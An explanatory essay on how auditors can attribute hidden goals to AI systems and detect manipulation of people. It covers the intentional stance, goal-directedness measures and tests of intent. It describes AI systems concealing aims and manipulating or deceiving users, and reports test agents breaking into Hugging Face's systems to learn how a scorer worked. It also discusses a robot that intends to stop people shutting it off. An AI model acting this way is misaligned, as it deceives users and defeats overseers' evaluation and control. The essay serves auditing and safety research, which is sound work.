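# Attributing hidden goals to AI systems and detecting their indirect influence on people

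## What it means to say an AI system has a hidden goal

A hidden goal, or hidden objective, is an outcome that an AI system acts to bring about but does not disclose, and that its users or developers do not know about. Such a goal is especially concerning when the system pursues it by changing what people believe, want or do. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about when an observer may attribute goals to a machine. The question now matters more in practice because large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, advise people and act on their behalf. An investigator who suspects a hidden goal has to establish that it exists, identify it, and find out whether it has affected anyone.

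Suppose a company gives its buyers an AI assistant that compares suppliers of industrial pumps. An auditor picks out 1,000 requests in which two suppliers, Arden and Bexley, offered equally good terms, and finds that the assistant recommended Arden 700 times. The auditor might now claim any of four things:

- The behaviour is biased. The tally is enough to show this, provided the terms really were equal.
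- Training rewarded the bias. Perhaps the people who rated the assistant's practice answers liked to see a familiar brand, and Arden was the familiar one. To show this the auditor needs the ratings.
- The system aims at the sale. In that case the recommendation is a means, and the assistant should change course when it stops working. If a buyer mentions that company rules forbid direct contracts with Arden, a mere habit of naming Arden would carry on as before, while a system that aims at the sale might suggest an Arden reseller.
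- The system conceals the aim. It might cite delivery times whenever a buyer asks for its reasons, or split its recommendations evenly whenever the request mentions an audit.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A bias can come from training text full of Arden's brochures, even if training never rewarded it. Training can also reward a bias without producing a system that aims at anything. And a system may never mention an aim because nobody asked, in which case the goal is hidden but the system isn't concealing it. Most of the philosophical difficulty is in defining "aims".

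### Three stances towards a machine

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) described three ways a person playing chess against a computer could try to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player works from the state of the machine's parts and the laws of nature. This would succeed in principle but is hopeless in practice, except for predicting breakdowns, such as that the machine will do nothing without power. From the design stance, the player assumes that the program will run as its designers intended and works through its instructions. From the intentional stance, the player works out the most rational move, given a set of goals, the rules of chess and the information the computer has. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of the day were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so the only practical way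 for opponents to predict a move was to assume the computer would play rationally.

The choice of stance is pragmatic. In defining such systems, Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to them explains and predicts what they do, not that they "really have" them. A critic who prefers the term "goal-specifications" will make the same predictions. So an auditor can write that the assistant aims to increase Arden's sales and mean only that this assumption predicts its recommendations better than the alternatives do, without first deciding whether the assistant has a mind.

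The comparison with alternatives is essential, because without it anything could be said to have goals. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) considered the lectern in his lecture room. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone knew that already. "The assistant wants to recommend whatever it recommends" is uninformative for the same reason. The aim of selling Arden's pumps is worth attributing to the assistant only if it predicts something that "names the familiar brand" does not, such as the turn to a reseller. Researchers have proposed formal measures of goal-directedness for such comparisons, though *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites the objection that behavioural methods work poorly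 when goals are coarse or tasks underspecified.

Different combinations of goals and beliefs can explain the same behaviour. The 700 recommendations fit an assistant that aims to increase Arden's sales and has accurate beliefs about pumps, but they fit equally well an assistant that aims to serve the buyer and falsely believes that Arden's pumps last longer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at an animal's drives, so its actions can reveal its beliefs. For language models both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, which makes attribution "very underdetermined". The auditor can narrow the options by deliberately changing one of the two, for instance by giving the assistant verified failure rates that favour Bexley and checking whether it still prefers Arden.

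Accounts of the intentional stance differ on how much successful prediction proves about the system itself. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the stance as a strategy that assumes nothing about a thing's real nature, and warns against taking behaviour that looks intentional as evidence of intentionality. By 1981 Dennett himself held a stronger view, that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. He held that observers are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it works is an objective fact. An audit does not need this stronger view.

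### The view that goals are internal states

Many philosophers think that successful prediction is the wrong test of whether a system has a belief or a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes the representational view, on which a person believes something only if a representation of it exists in the mind and plays the right part in reasoning and action. Jerry Fodor, one of the view's best-known defenders, thought these representations were sentences in an internal language of thought. The entry concerns belief, but the same reasoning extends to goals: a system has a goal only if some internal state represents the outcome and helps to cause the behaviour. On this view, predicting a system's behaviour well by assuming it has a goal is evidence of the goal but not proof, because a different mechanism could produce the same behaviour.

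In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for such states. They count a state as a goal only if it exists before the action begins, allows different means in different surroundings, and persists while the action goes on. They gave a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, lists of two to four small programming tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes, and stopped it just before it started the next one. In 122 of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, they found activity that encoded the coming task. They fed this activity into a separate run of the model and asked it to describe the operation. The description matched the code that came next in about 60 per cent of cases when the activity was taken from the end of the preceding line, and in over 90 per cent when it was taken from the indentation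 of the new line. When they moved the activity into a program in another language, C++, the model carried out the same operation in different code, with an average success rate of about 87 per cent and a maximum of 96 per cent.

The encoding also lasted while the model wrote the code for each task. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rebuilding it, rather than carrying it forward, by rereading the task description and comparing it with the code so far. This limits what an auditor can conclude from the result, because every task in the main experiment was stated explicitly in the prompt. A goal that came from training would not be there to reread, so the model would have to draw it from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They also report that readings from the same heads were informative about the intentions of a misaligned model, so the method may work beyond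 its original setting.

Philosophers who have applied both views to language models have not reached a clear verdict. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), conclude that the models do have robust internal representations of the world. They think it is still open whether the models' outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation, because the evidence from behaviour in games is suggestive but not decisive. Auditors therefore have reason to collect both kinds of evidence where access allows. A goal that predicts behaviour in new situations and also matches an internal state that drives the behaviour should satisfy proponents of either view.

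### Final and instrumental goals

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps bring about something else. If the pump assistant aims to make sales for Arden, then convincing the buyer that Bexley is unreliable is an instrumental goal. The sale may be instrumental too, perhaps as a way to get a high score from whoever evaluates the assistant. An auditor can test whether a goal is instrumental, because the system should drop an instrumental goal when it no longer serves its purpose.

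Systems with very different final goals can share instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, gaining resources or avoiding interference. Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that capable systems will tend to pursue these shared instrumental goals. If it is right, a system's attempt to gain wider access to a network reveals little about its final goal, since almost any final goal could explain the behaviour.

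### Where a hidden goal can come from

A flawed reward is the source researchers discuss most. Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, but a highly rated answer does not always help the user. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) suggest this may be why language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, since a confident tone may win a rater's approval for an incorrect answer. The reward is also an unreliable guide to what a system has learned. The paper cites experiments in which systems with perfect accuracy in training pursued different goals in unfamiliar environments. A model can also learn manipulative behaviour without a reward, by imitating the novels and internet text in its training data.

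A developer, or an intruder with access to the training process, could also implant a goal on purpose, for example by training a model to favour Arden and to deny it. Researchers do a harmless version of this to measure how well their detection methods work. They build a test model, called a model organism, with a hidden behaviour that they don't reveal to the auditors.

An operator, meaning the business that deploys a model in its own product, can give the model a hidden goal without training it, by writing the goal into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the user normally does not see. In experiments at Google DeepMind, described in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave a model a covert goal and let it talk to members of the public. In one condition they also told it to use manipulative techniques; in another they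 gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes work by Sabour and colleagues in which agents with hidden objectives steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions even without instructions about tactics. When a goal is hidden in this way, the operator knows about it, but the user does not, and the model's developer may not either.

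Finally, a system may adopt a goal partway through a hard task. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. Such a goal may exist only during a single run, so the run's records may be the only place an auditor can find it. For goals from the other sources, an auditor can examine the training data and ratings, the weights, and the system prompt.

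### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

A system that pursues a goal through people can do so in ways that differ greatly in how they treat the person. The literature does not draw the lines in quite the same places. Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence directed at changing a belief or behaviour and count manipulation as a harmful part of it. Carroll and colleagues set the two against each other. Much of the disagreement disappears if "rational persuasion" names the benign kind. Applied to the pump assistant, the terms come out as follows:

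- Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, openly, and leaves the person to weigh them. The assistant shows the buyer Arden's failure rates and where they come from.
- Manipulation works by bypassing or weakening the person's reasoning, often covertly. The assistant has learned that a pump failure once cost this buyer a promotion, and it brings up breakdowns whenever the conversation turns to Bexley.
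- Deception deliberately causes a false belief, and both groups class it as a special case of manipulation. It can make do with true statements: the assistant mentions Bexley's one product recall and leaves out Arden's five.
- Coercion removes the acceptable alternatives. The assistant refuses to process an order from anyone but Arden, and the buyer, whose reasoning is perfectly intact, gives in.

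Some cases are still hard to classify. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet do not appeal to reason and may give the smoker no new information, but as Carroll and colleagues observe, they do not seem clearly manipulative.

### What an observer can and cannot see

Carroll and colleagues judge whether an AI system manipulates people by examining four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. None of these is easy to inspect, though some are easier than others.

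An AI system has an incentive to influence people when doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. Someone with full access to the training set-up can often identify such an incentive by checking whether the system's actions can affect the reward by changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, but an outsider who sees only conversations cannot. Even when the incentive exists, the system may not have responded to it, because training was too short or the system too weak to discover the behaviour.

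Intent covers that gap. Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system when an observer can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about minds or moral status. Formal tests of intention exist, but they generally require access to the system's objective and its model of the world, and neither is readily accessible in a language model. Intent is therefore the hardest of the four to establish. But without it, a definition of manipulation could include accidents. A system that tries actions at random in training may happen to take one that is covert, harmful and well rewarded, and it would be odd to call that manipulation.

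Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking people directly is a poor way to measure it, because they may misunderstand how the system works, and asking whether it changed their mind encourages them to say yes. Researchers can instead measure how well people understand the system, but this is only a proxy for covertness.

Part of the evidence for harm is visible, because an experimenter can record what people believe and do before and after they use a system. But people change anyway, so calling a change harmful requires saying how they would have fared without the system. It also requires judging which changes are bad. A program that orders mathematics exercises is meant to change what pupils believe, and nobody objects. Akbulut and colleagues avoid part of this problem by separating process harm from outcome harm. Process harm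 is the damage a manipulative attempt does to a person's ability to decide, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm depends on whether the person changed and was worse off as a result. An evaluator can count manipulative attempts in a transcript before a product is released.

An observer therefore sees mostly text and changes in people directly. With the developer's cooperation, the observer can also see incentives, but must still infer intent.

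### Three routes of indirect influence

Indirect influence means bringing about an outcome by changing what a person believes, wants or does. The simplest form is persuading the user, as when the pump assistant argues for Arden within a single conversation. One transcript then contains the whole attempt, and an experimenter can compare users who saw the argument with users who did not.

A slower route is to change the user's preferences gradually. Carroll and colleagues discuss recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a user sees. A recommender rewarded for engagement over a long period has an incentive to make users more predictable or easier to engage. It might lead them into a long video series that they finish only because they have already spent so much time on it, even though no single recommendation looks wrong. Evidence from deployed systems is suggestive at best. Companies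 have had to push angry content and clickbait down their rankings, which is what one would expect if the systems had learned to exploit such content, but the behaviour of publishers and audiences could also explain much of this.

The system can also influence a third person. For example, the buyer may prefer Bexley, but the finance director must approve the order and reads only the assistant's summary. If the summary dwells on Bexley's debts, the director may reject the order even though the buyer's opinion has not changed. An auditor who studied only the buyer's conversations and beliefs would find no sign of this influence. This is the easiest of the three routes to miss, because the person influenced may never have used the system.

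### The order of an investigation

An investigator starts with the system's behaviour and asks whether a goal predicts it better than a simpler explanation, such as a habit or a mistaken belief. If it does, the investigator separates the effects the system acts to produce from those that merely follow from its actions. A buyer's changed opinion, for example, may be either. The investigator then examines the training for incentives to influence people, audits the model with whatever access the developer grants, and reads the records of its reasoning and actions for signs of motive. These steps don't show whether anyone changed their mind, so the investigator also needs experiments with a control group, and then evidence from real use, including about people who never spoke to the system.

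## Checking whether a goal explains the behaviour

The standard method for working out a goal from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward (a number that scores each outcome) that would explain the behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Given the pump assistant's recommendations, the inverse method would look for a reward under which they were the best available choices, or close to the best.

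Many different rewards can fit the same behaviour. If every outcome is worth zero, for example, no action is better than any other, so any behaviour is optimal. Researchers have discussed this kind of ambiguity since Ng and Russell's 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning. Some of it is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change the agent's preferences. Some of it goes away if the observer can watch an optimal agent in enough different environments. But real agents make mistakes, and that creates an ambiguity that more watching cannot remove.

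### One record of behaviour, many goals

A system needs some way of choosing actions that serve its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the planner in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). The planner contains all of the system's competence and biases. If R is the reward, p the planner and π the resulting policy (the rule that fixes what the system does in each situation), then p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

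For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. Suppose the pump assistant always recommends Arden. At least three explanations fit:

- It values recommending Arden and competently picks whatever it values most.
- It values avoiding Arden and always picks whatever it values least.
- It values nothing, and its planner produces these recommendations whatever the reward.

All three predict the same action in every possible situation, so the auditor could watch forever without separating them.

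Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a system's behaviour doesn't reveal its goal if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Any pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour also generates it, so a description of the pair can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour alone. The three explanations above come very close to that minimum, because a short program can build each of them from the policy. A realistic account of the system's goals and biases will usually be longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner also gives an account of about the same length with the opposite goal. The argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language, and someone could contrive a language in which the realistic account is the shortest.

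Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about machines that learn what people want, but their argument applies equally to people trying to learn what a machine wants. They conclude that the observer must make assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation alone can't supply. People constantly make such assumptions when they judge one another's mistakes, and they often agree. For the pump assistant, the obvious assumption is that it is reasonably good at getting what it aims at. An auditor who assumes this can rule out the possibility that the assistant always does the opposite of what it wants, but should record the assumption.

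The auditor's job is also easier than recovering the one true reward. The auditor already suspects that the assistant is trying to increase Arden's sales, and needs to know how much better that goal predicts the behaviour than a simpler description does.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) expresses this comparison as a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In its example, a mouse is in the middle of a row of three squares, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be in the left or right square. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. The calculation has four steps.

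1. The investigator lists the variables (where the cheese is, which way the mouse moves, whether it gets the cheese), marks the move as the decision, and proposes a goal. Here the goal is worth +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
2. For each average level of success that the mouse could achieve, the investigator finds the most random behaviour that achieves it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name. The point of choosing the most random behaviour is to avoid assuming anything about the mouse beyond the goal and its level of success.
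3. From this set of model mice, from hopeless to perfect, the investigator picks the one that best predicts the real mouse. The test of a prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did.
4. The investigator subtracts the score of a predictor that gives every option the same probability.

In symbols, the goal-directedness of a policy π towards a goal U is

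$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{*}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log \pi^{*}(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log \tfrac{1}{n_D}\Big)\Big]$$

Here π* ranges over the model behaviours from step 2, D ranges over the system's decisions, Pa_D is the information available at each decision, and n_D is the number of options. E is an average over the system's actual behaviour. With a single decision, as here, the model behaviours choose each move with probability proportional to exp(β × the expected value of that move), where β represents rationality. At β = 0 the model mouse moves at random, and as β grows it more reliably chooses the move with the highest expected value.

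With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits. A predictor that gives each direction a probability of one half scores log₂(½) = −1. If the real mouse always goes the right way, the best model mouse is perfectly rational and predicts each move with certainty, which scores 0. The real mouse's score is the difference, 1 bit. If the mouse goes the right way 90 per cent of the time, so does the best model (β is about 1.1), and the model's average score is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or −0.47. The real mouse then scores 0.53 bits, so one mistake in ten nearly halves its score. A mouse that goes the right way half the time is no more predictable with the goal than without it, and scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their scores are 0.69 for a perfect mouse and 0.19 for one that is right 80 per cent of the time. In bits these are 1 and 0.28.

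Multiplying all the values in the goal by ten doesn't change the score, and a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, so an auditor can't directly compare scores from tasks of different sizes. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour depends on the cheese just as reliably. MacDermott and colleagues mention an easy fix, which is to put a minus sign on the score of any system that does worse than chance.

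The pump assistant's 700 recommendations out of 1,000 score about 0.12 bits each for the goal of selling Arden's pumps, assuming buyers follow the advice. A habit of naming Arden 70 per cent of the time would get the same score. The measure compares the goal only with chance, and a habit explains the recommendations much better than chance does. To tell the goal from the habit, the auditor still needs cases like the buyer who cannot sign a contract with Arden directly.

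### When the investigator doesn't know the goal

Investigators often suspect that a system is pursuing a goal without knowing which one. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to change its users' preferences in an unknown direction. For such cases they define a second version of MEG. The investigator chooses the variables that the goal might concern, calculates the score for every goal in a large class, and keeps the highest score. In practice, a small neural network represents the possible goals, and an algorithm adjusts it step by step to improve the prediction. The search can stop at a goal that predicts less well than the best one, so its result is only a lower bound on the highest score.

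They also prove a theorem that matters for indirect influence. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it will score at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one, provided the class of goals is wide enough. So if the assistant can affect Arden's sales only through the buyer's opinion, an auditor could look for goal-directedness towards the opinion without waiting for the sales figures.

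The experiments used CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, while a wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff along the top edge. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues tested policies that acted at random some of the time. As the share of random actions rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the score for the true goal fell from 2.4 to almost zero, and the score for an unknown goal fell from 26.1 to 0.09. The score for the true goal was strikingly low even with 10 per cent random actions. One likely reason is that the model agents in step 2 make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas these policies made random mistakes everywhere, including next to the cliff.

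In another experiment, the agents behaved optimally and the target grew from one square to four, which made the goal easier. The known-goal score was 37.8 for one square, then 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 for two, three and four. When many different behaviours would succeed, success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The unknown-goal score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and so looked like an agent with a narrower goal. An investigator who relied on the unknown-goal version would find strong goal-directedness but might name a goal more specific than the real one. The unknown-goal score is also only a lower bound, and for the one-square target the search found 34.3, less than the known goal's 37.8.

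CliffWorld is tiny, and the method may need too much computation in much larger environments. It also requires running different policies in the environment, so transcripts alone aren't enough. The choice of variables matters most. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score for the "goal" of performing exactly those actions, so MacDermott and colleagues think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little. The variables have to describe something outside the system, such as what the buyer orders.

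### Agent or device

An older proposal compares the goal with a stronger alternative than chance. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) ask whether a system is easier to describe by what it achieves or by how it reacts. They treat a device as a rule that connects inputs to outputs, and an agent as a goal pursued with reasonable competence. A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws explain its curved path and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. The neural network that chose moves for AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is short and a mechanical description would list an enormous number of weights. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

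The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Let M_a be the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged together, give to the observed actions, and M_d the same for the device descriptions. If the observer starts with no preference between them,

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{actions})=\frac{M_a}{M_a+M_d}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions were "it wants the red balloon" and the same for the other colours. The device descriptions were rules that determined the next move from the last move and whatever was directly ahead. In the table, a lower number means the description predicted the path better.

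| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then another; agent's goal fixed | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| The same path; agent may change its goal | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
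| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

These values are logarithms, so modest differences between them mean large differences in the odds. The straight path favours the agent by more than 900 to 1. The triangle made exactly the same moves in the fourth and fifth rows, but the conclusion reversed when Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change goals. They acknowledge that the result is a subjective probability that depends on what the observer knows and assumes.

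The same arithmetic would work for the pump assistant. Suppose the auditor writes down two predictions before running any tests. If the assistant is pursuing Arden's sales, it will suggest a reseller in 80 per cent of the cases where direct contracts are forbidden. If it merely has a habit of naming Arden, it will do so in 5 per cent. The auditor then runs ten such cases, and the assistant suggests a reseller in seven. The odds in favour of the goal are (0.80/0.05)⁷ × (0.20/0.95)³, or about 2.5 million to 1. This is overwhelming evidence for the goal over the habit, but it doesn't rule out an explanation the auditor didn't think of, such as a list of approved resellers in the operator's system prompt.

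### Whether the system would adapt

Both measures can go wrong when a system's behaviour fits a goal by accident. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, and the goal of blocking the pipe would then "predict" its behaviour perfectly. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example against Orseau's approach, which considers only what a system actually does. It instead defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

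In one example, a mouse lives on ice. It chooses to go left or right and ends up on that side 75 per cent of the time; otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so the mouse goes right. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn about the change, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. The experimenter could instead leave the cheese mostly on the right and make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. A mouse that wants cheese would then also go left, in order to slip right. The next section covers further experiments of this kind, which can show which outcome the mouse cares about for its own sake.

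A mouse can't respond to a change in what its actions do unless it knows about the change, so the experimenter has to give it a chance to find out. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will carry on as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The policy is frozen after training and won't adapt, but retraining under new conditions would have produced a different policy.

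This criterion is hard to apply to language models. Their weights are also usually frozen in use, but a user can tell a model that the world has changed, and it may act differently as a result. Whether this counts as adapting depends on how the investigator diagrams the situation. The investigator could treat the news about Arden's contracts as a change in how the assistant's actions affect the world, or as another input to a fixed rule. MacDermott and colleagues object to the criterion for this reason. The investigator has to label some variables as "mechanisms", meaning the rules by which other variables behave, and the theory gives no way to decide which ones they are. Their version of the mouse and Kenton's have the same causal structure, yet an investigator using the criterion would identify an agent in only one of the diagrams. They also dislike its yes-or-no answer, since goal-directedness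 seems to come in degrees.

Kenton and colleagues admit that their results depend on the variables chosen. If the investigator leaves out the system's real goal, the method will identify whatever leads to it as the goal. Still, MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion has one clear advantage over MEG. MEG scores a system only in the situations it actually meets, so a goal that coincided with the real one in those situations can score just as well. Changing the situation can distinguish the two goals. For an audit, it is sensible to combine the two ideas by altering what the assistant's actions achieve and then checking which description predicts its new behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues leave a formal version of this to future work.

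### Tests on language models

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to find a measure that takes little enough computation to use on language models. They imagine producing a policy either by picking one at random or by picking a random reward and then finding a policy that is nearly optimal for it. They count a policy as more goal-directed the more likely it is under the second method relative to the first. They also use a stricter comparison, between policies that are good for rewards spread over many situations and policies that are good for sparse rewards, which give reward in only a few. Sparse rewards should favour systems that plan ahead. Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate them.

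In 10,000 small artificial decision problems, the most useful feature for the classifier was whether a policy stayed where it was. The policies it rated as more goal-directed stayed put less and kept more options open. Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B, an open language model from 2023, on mathematics problems. One copy received feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word), and another received feedback on one random token per passage, as a stand-in for sparse reward. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could distinguish the two. It still worked on copies fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems, and it placed a copy with feedback on ten tokens between the two.

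This shows that the way a model was trained can leave a recognisable trace inside it, but it is much weaker evidence about the model's goals. Nobody knew independently that the one-token model was pursuing a goal or that the every-token model wasn't, so the classifier may have learned only to detect a training method. Xu and Rivera say that ground truth is hard to establish here.

Later work has also tried to tell whether a system fails to achieve something because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a method that Everitt and colleagues published the same year. The method measures a model's abilities in controlled tasks, calculates how well a model with those abilities could do in a larger task, and compares this with what the model does. This would supply some of the information that Armstrong and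 Mindermann found missing, because it measures the planner separately from the goal. But it depends on the model doing its best in the ability tests, and a model hiding a goal might not do so.

### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard think this whole line of work is mistaken because goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They argue, separately for behaviour and for internal states, that every method measures how well a system fits the investigator's model of it.

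Some of their objections to behavioural measures are technical. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse that desperately wants cheese will look just like one that doesn't care. MEG gives both of them zero, but no behaviour could score higher in that grid, so the zero doesn't show whether a mouse wants cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that more careful definitions could deal with cases like this. They are more worried about saying what the goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might be satisfied with legally owning the cheese. Similarly, the pump assistant might be pursuing Arden's sales, the sales of any familiar brand, or only sales this quarter. An auditor can test some of these possibilities by replacing Arden with another well-known brand, but no finite set of tests will exclude all the variations, because the auditor can always add one more condition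 to the goal.

Another objection is that the usual models contain a single agent in surroundings that have no goals of their own. If two mice want the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This objection is particularly serious for indirect influence, because a person being persuaded also has goals and may be trying to guess what the assistant is trying to do.

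Looking inside the system avoids some of these difficulties but creates others. Two systems could pursue the same goal through entirely different internal mechanisms, so findings about one may not apply to the other. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might reliably find cheese while internally searching only for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks. They then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifier did no better than chance.

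That experiment gives the argument little support, because sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal and the classifier used raw weights, where the same function can take countless forms. Researchers have done better with activations, a system's internal state while it works, as Sen Sharma and colleagues did with their coding model. Such a finding still extends only so far to other models, because their machinery may differ.

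The best reply to the sceptics is that a measure can depend on a model and still be predictive. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves discuss this reply, which grants that goals may be elusive in theory but holds that the assumptions behind the measures are useful approximations and that the measures are one tool among several. They are willing to accept this if researchers state their assumptions openly and use the methods only where they fit. They prefer to watch how systems behave in realistic simulations without trying to identify goals, though they concede that a simulation may soon be out of date because the ways people use AI keep changing.

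An investigator who accepts this reply can no longer claim to have found the system's one goal, independent of how anyone describes it. Two investigators who choose different variables may get different answers, and they can't use the measure to decide who is right. A low score may only mean that they looked at the wrong outcome. The measures' designers had mostly conceded this already. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective, and MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures the evidence that a particular set of variables provides.

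Whichever description an auditor chooses, its predictions can still turn out to be wrong. If one auditor says that the assistant pursues Arden's sales and another says that it only has a habit, they can each write down what it will do in a hundred new cases and see whose predictions are more accurate. If the goal predicts better, it is the better guide to those cases and others like them, which is enough to justify looking further. The claim should come with a list of the rival explanations and situations tested, since a new rival or situation could still overturn it.

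## Telling intended effects from side effects

An observer can predict a system's behaviour well from a goal and still not know which of its effects the system acts to produce. When the pump assistant steers a buyer to Arden, the buyer may also come to distrust Bexley and to rely on the assistant for other purchases. Either change could be a means to the sale or only a side effect. The difference matters because a system that acts to produce an effect will tend to look for another way to produce it if someone blocks the first.

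Researchers have no agreed formal definition of intention for AI. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), Shoham and Leyton-Brown called the attempt to write one "the road to hell" in a standard textbook. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) nevertheless propose one in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Under their definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. An investigator can test this by guaranteeing the outcome under the other action and checking whether the agent still has a reason to choose the original one.

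Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If something else were going to destroy the car anyway, Bob would still want the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to collect the money.

The same test identifies instrumental goals. To fetch coffee, a robot has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching the robot off before it finishes. If someone handed it the beans, it could skip that step and do the rest, so it intends to get the beans. By the same reasoning, it intends to stop people from switching it off, although nobody asked it to.

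A side effect can still be blameworthy. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, discusses a plane owner who bombs his own aircraft for the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. English courts let a jury find intent in such cases, and lawyers call this oblique intent. Ashton's formal definition counts a side effect as obliquely intended if it is very likely given the action, or very likely given that the intended outcome occurs. The second condition covers a bomb with only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, because the passengers die in every case where the insurer pays. Oblique intent may be easier to establish in an algorithm because it does not require knowing whether the agent wanted the side effect. Ward and colleagues' test is for direct intent, which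 is stricter.

### Several reasons, and chance

The simple test fails when an agent has more reasons to act than it needs. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, wants her friends to think well of her, and values the tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 6, so donating is worth 12 − 6 = 6. If she were going to get one benefit anyway, keeping her money would be worth 4. She would still donate, whichever benefit that was, so by the simple test she intended none of the three.

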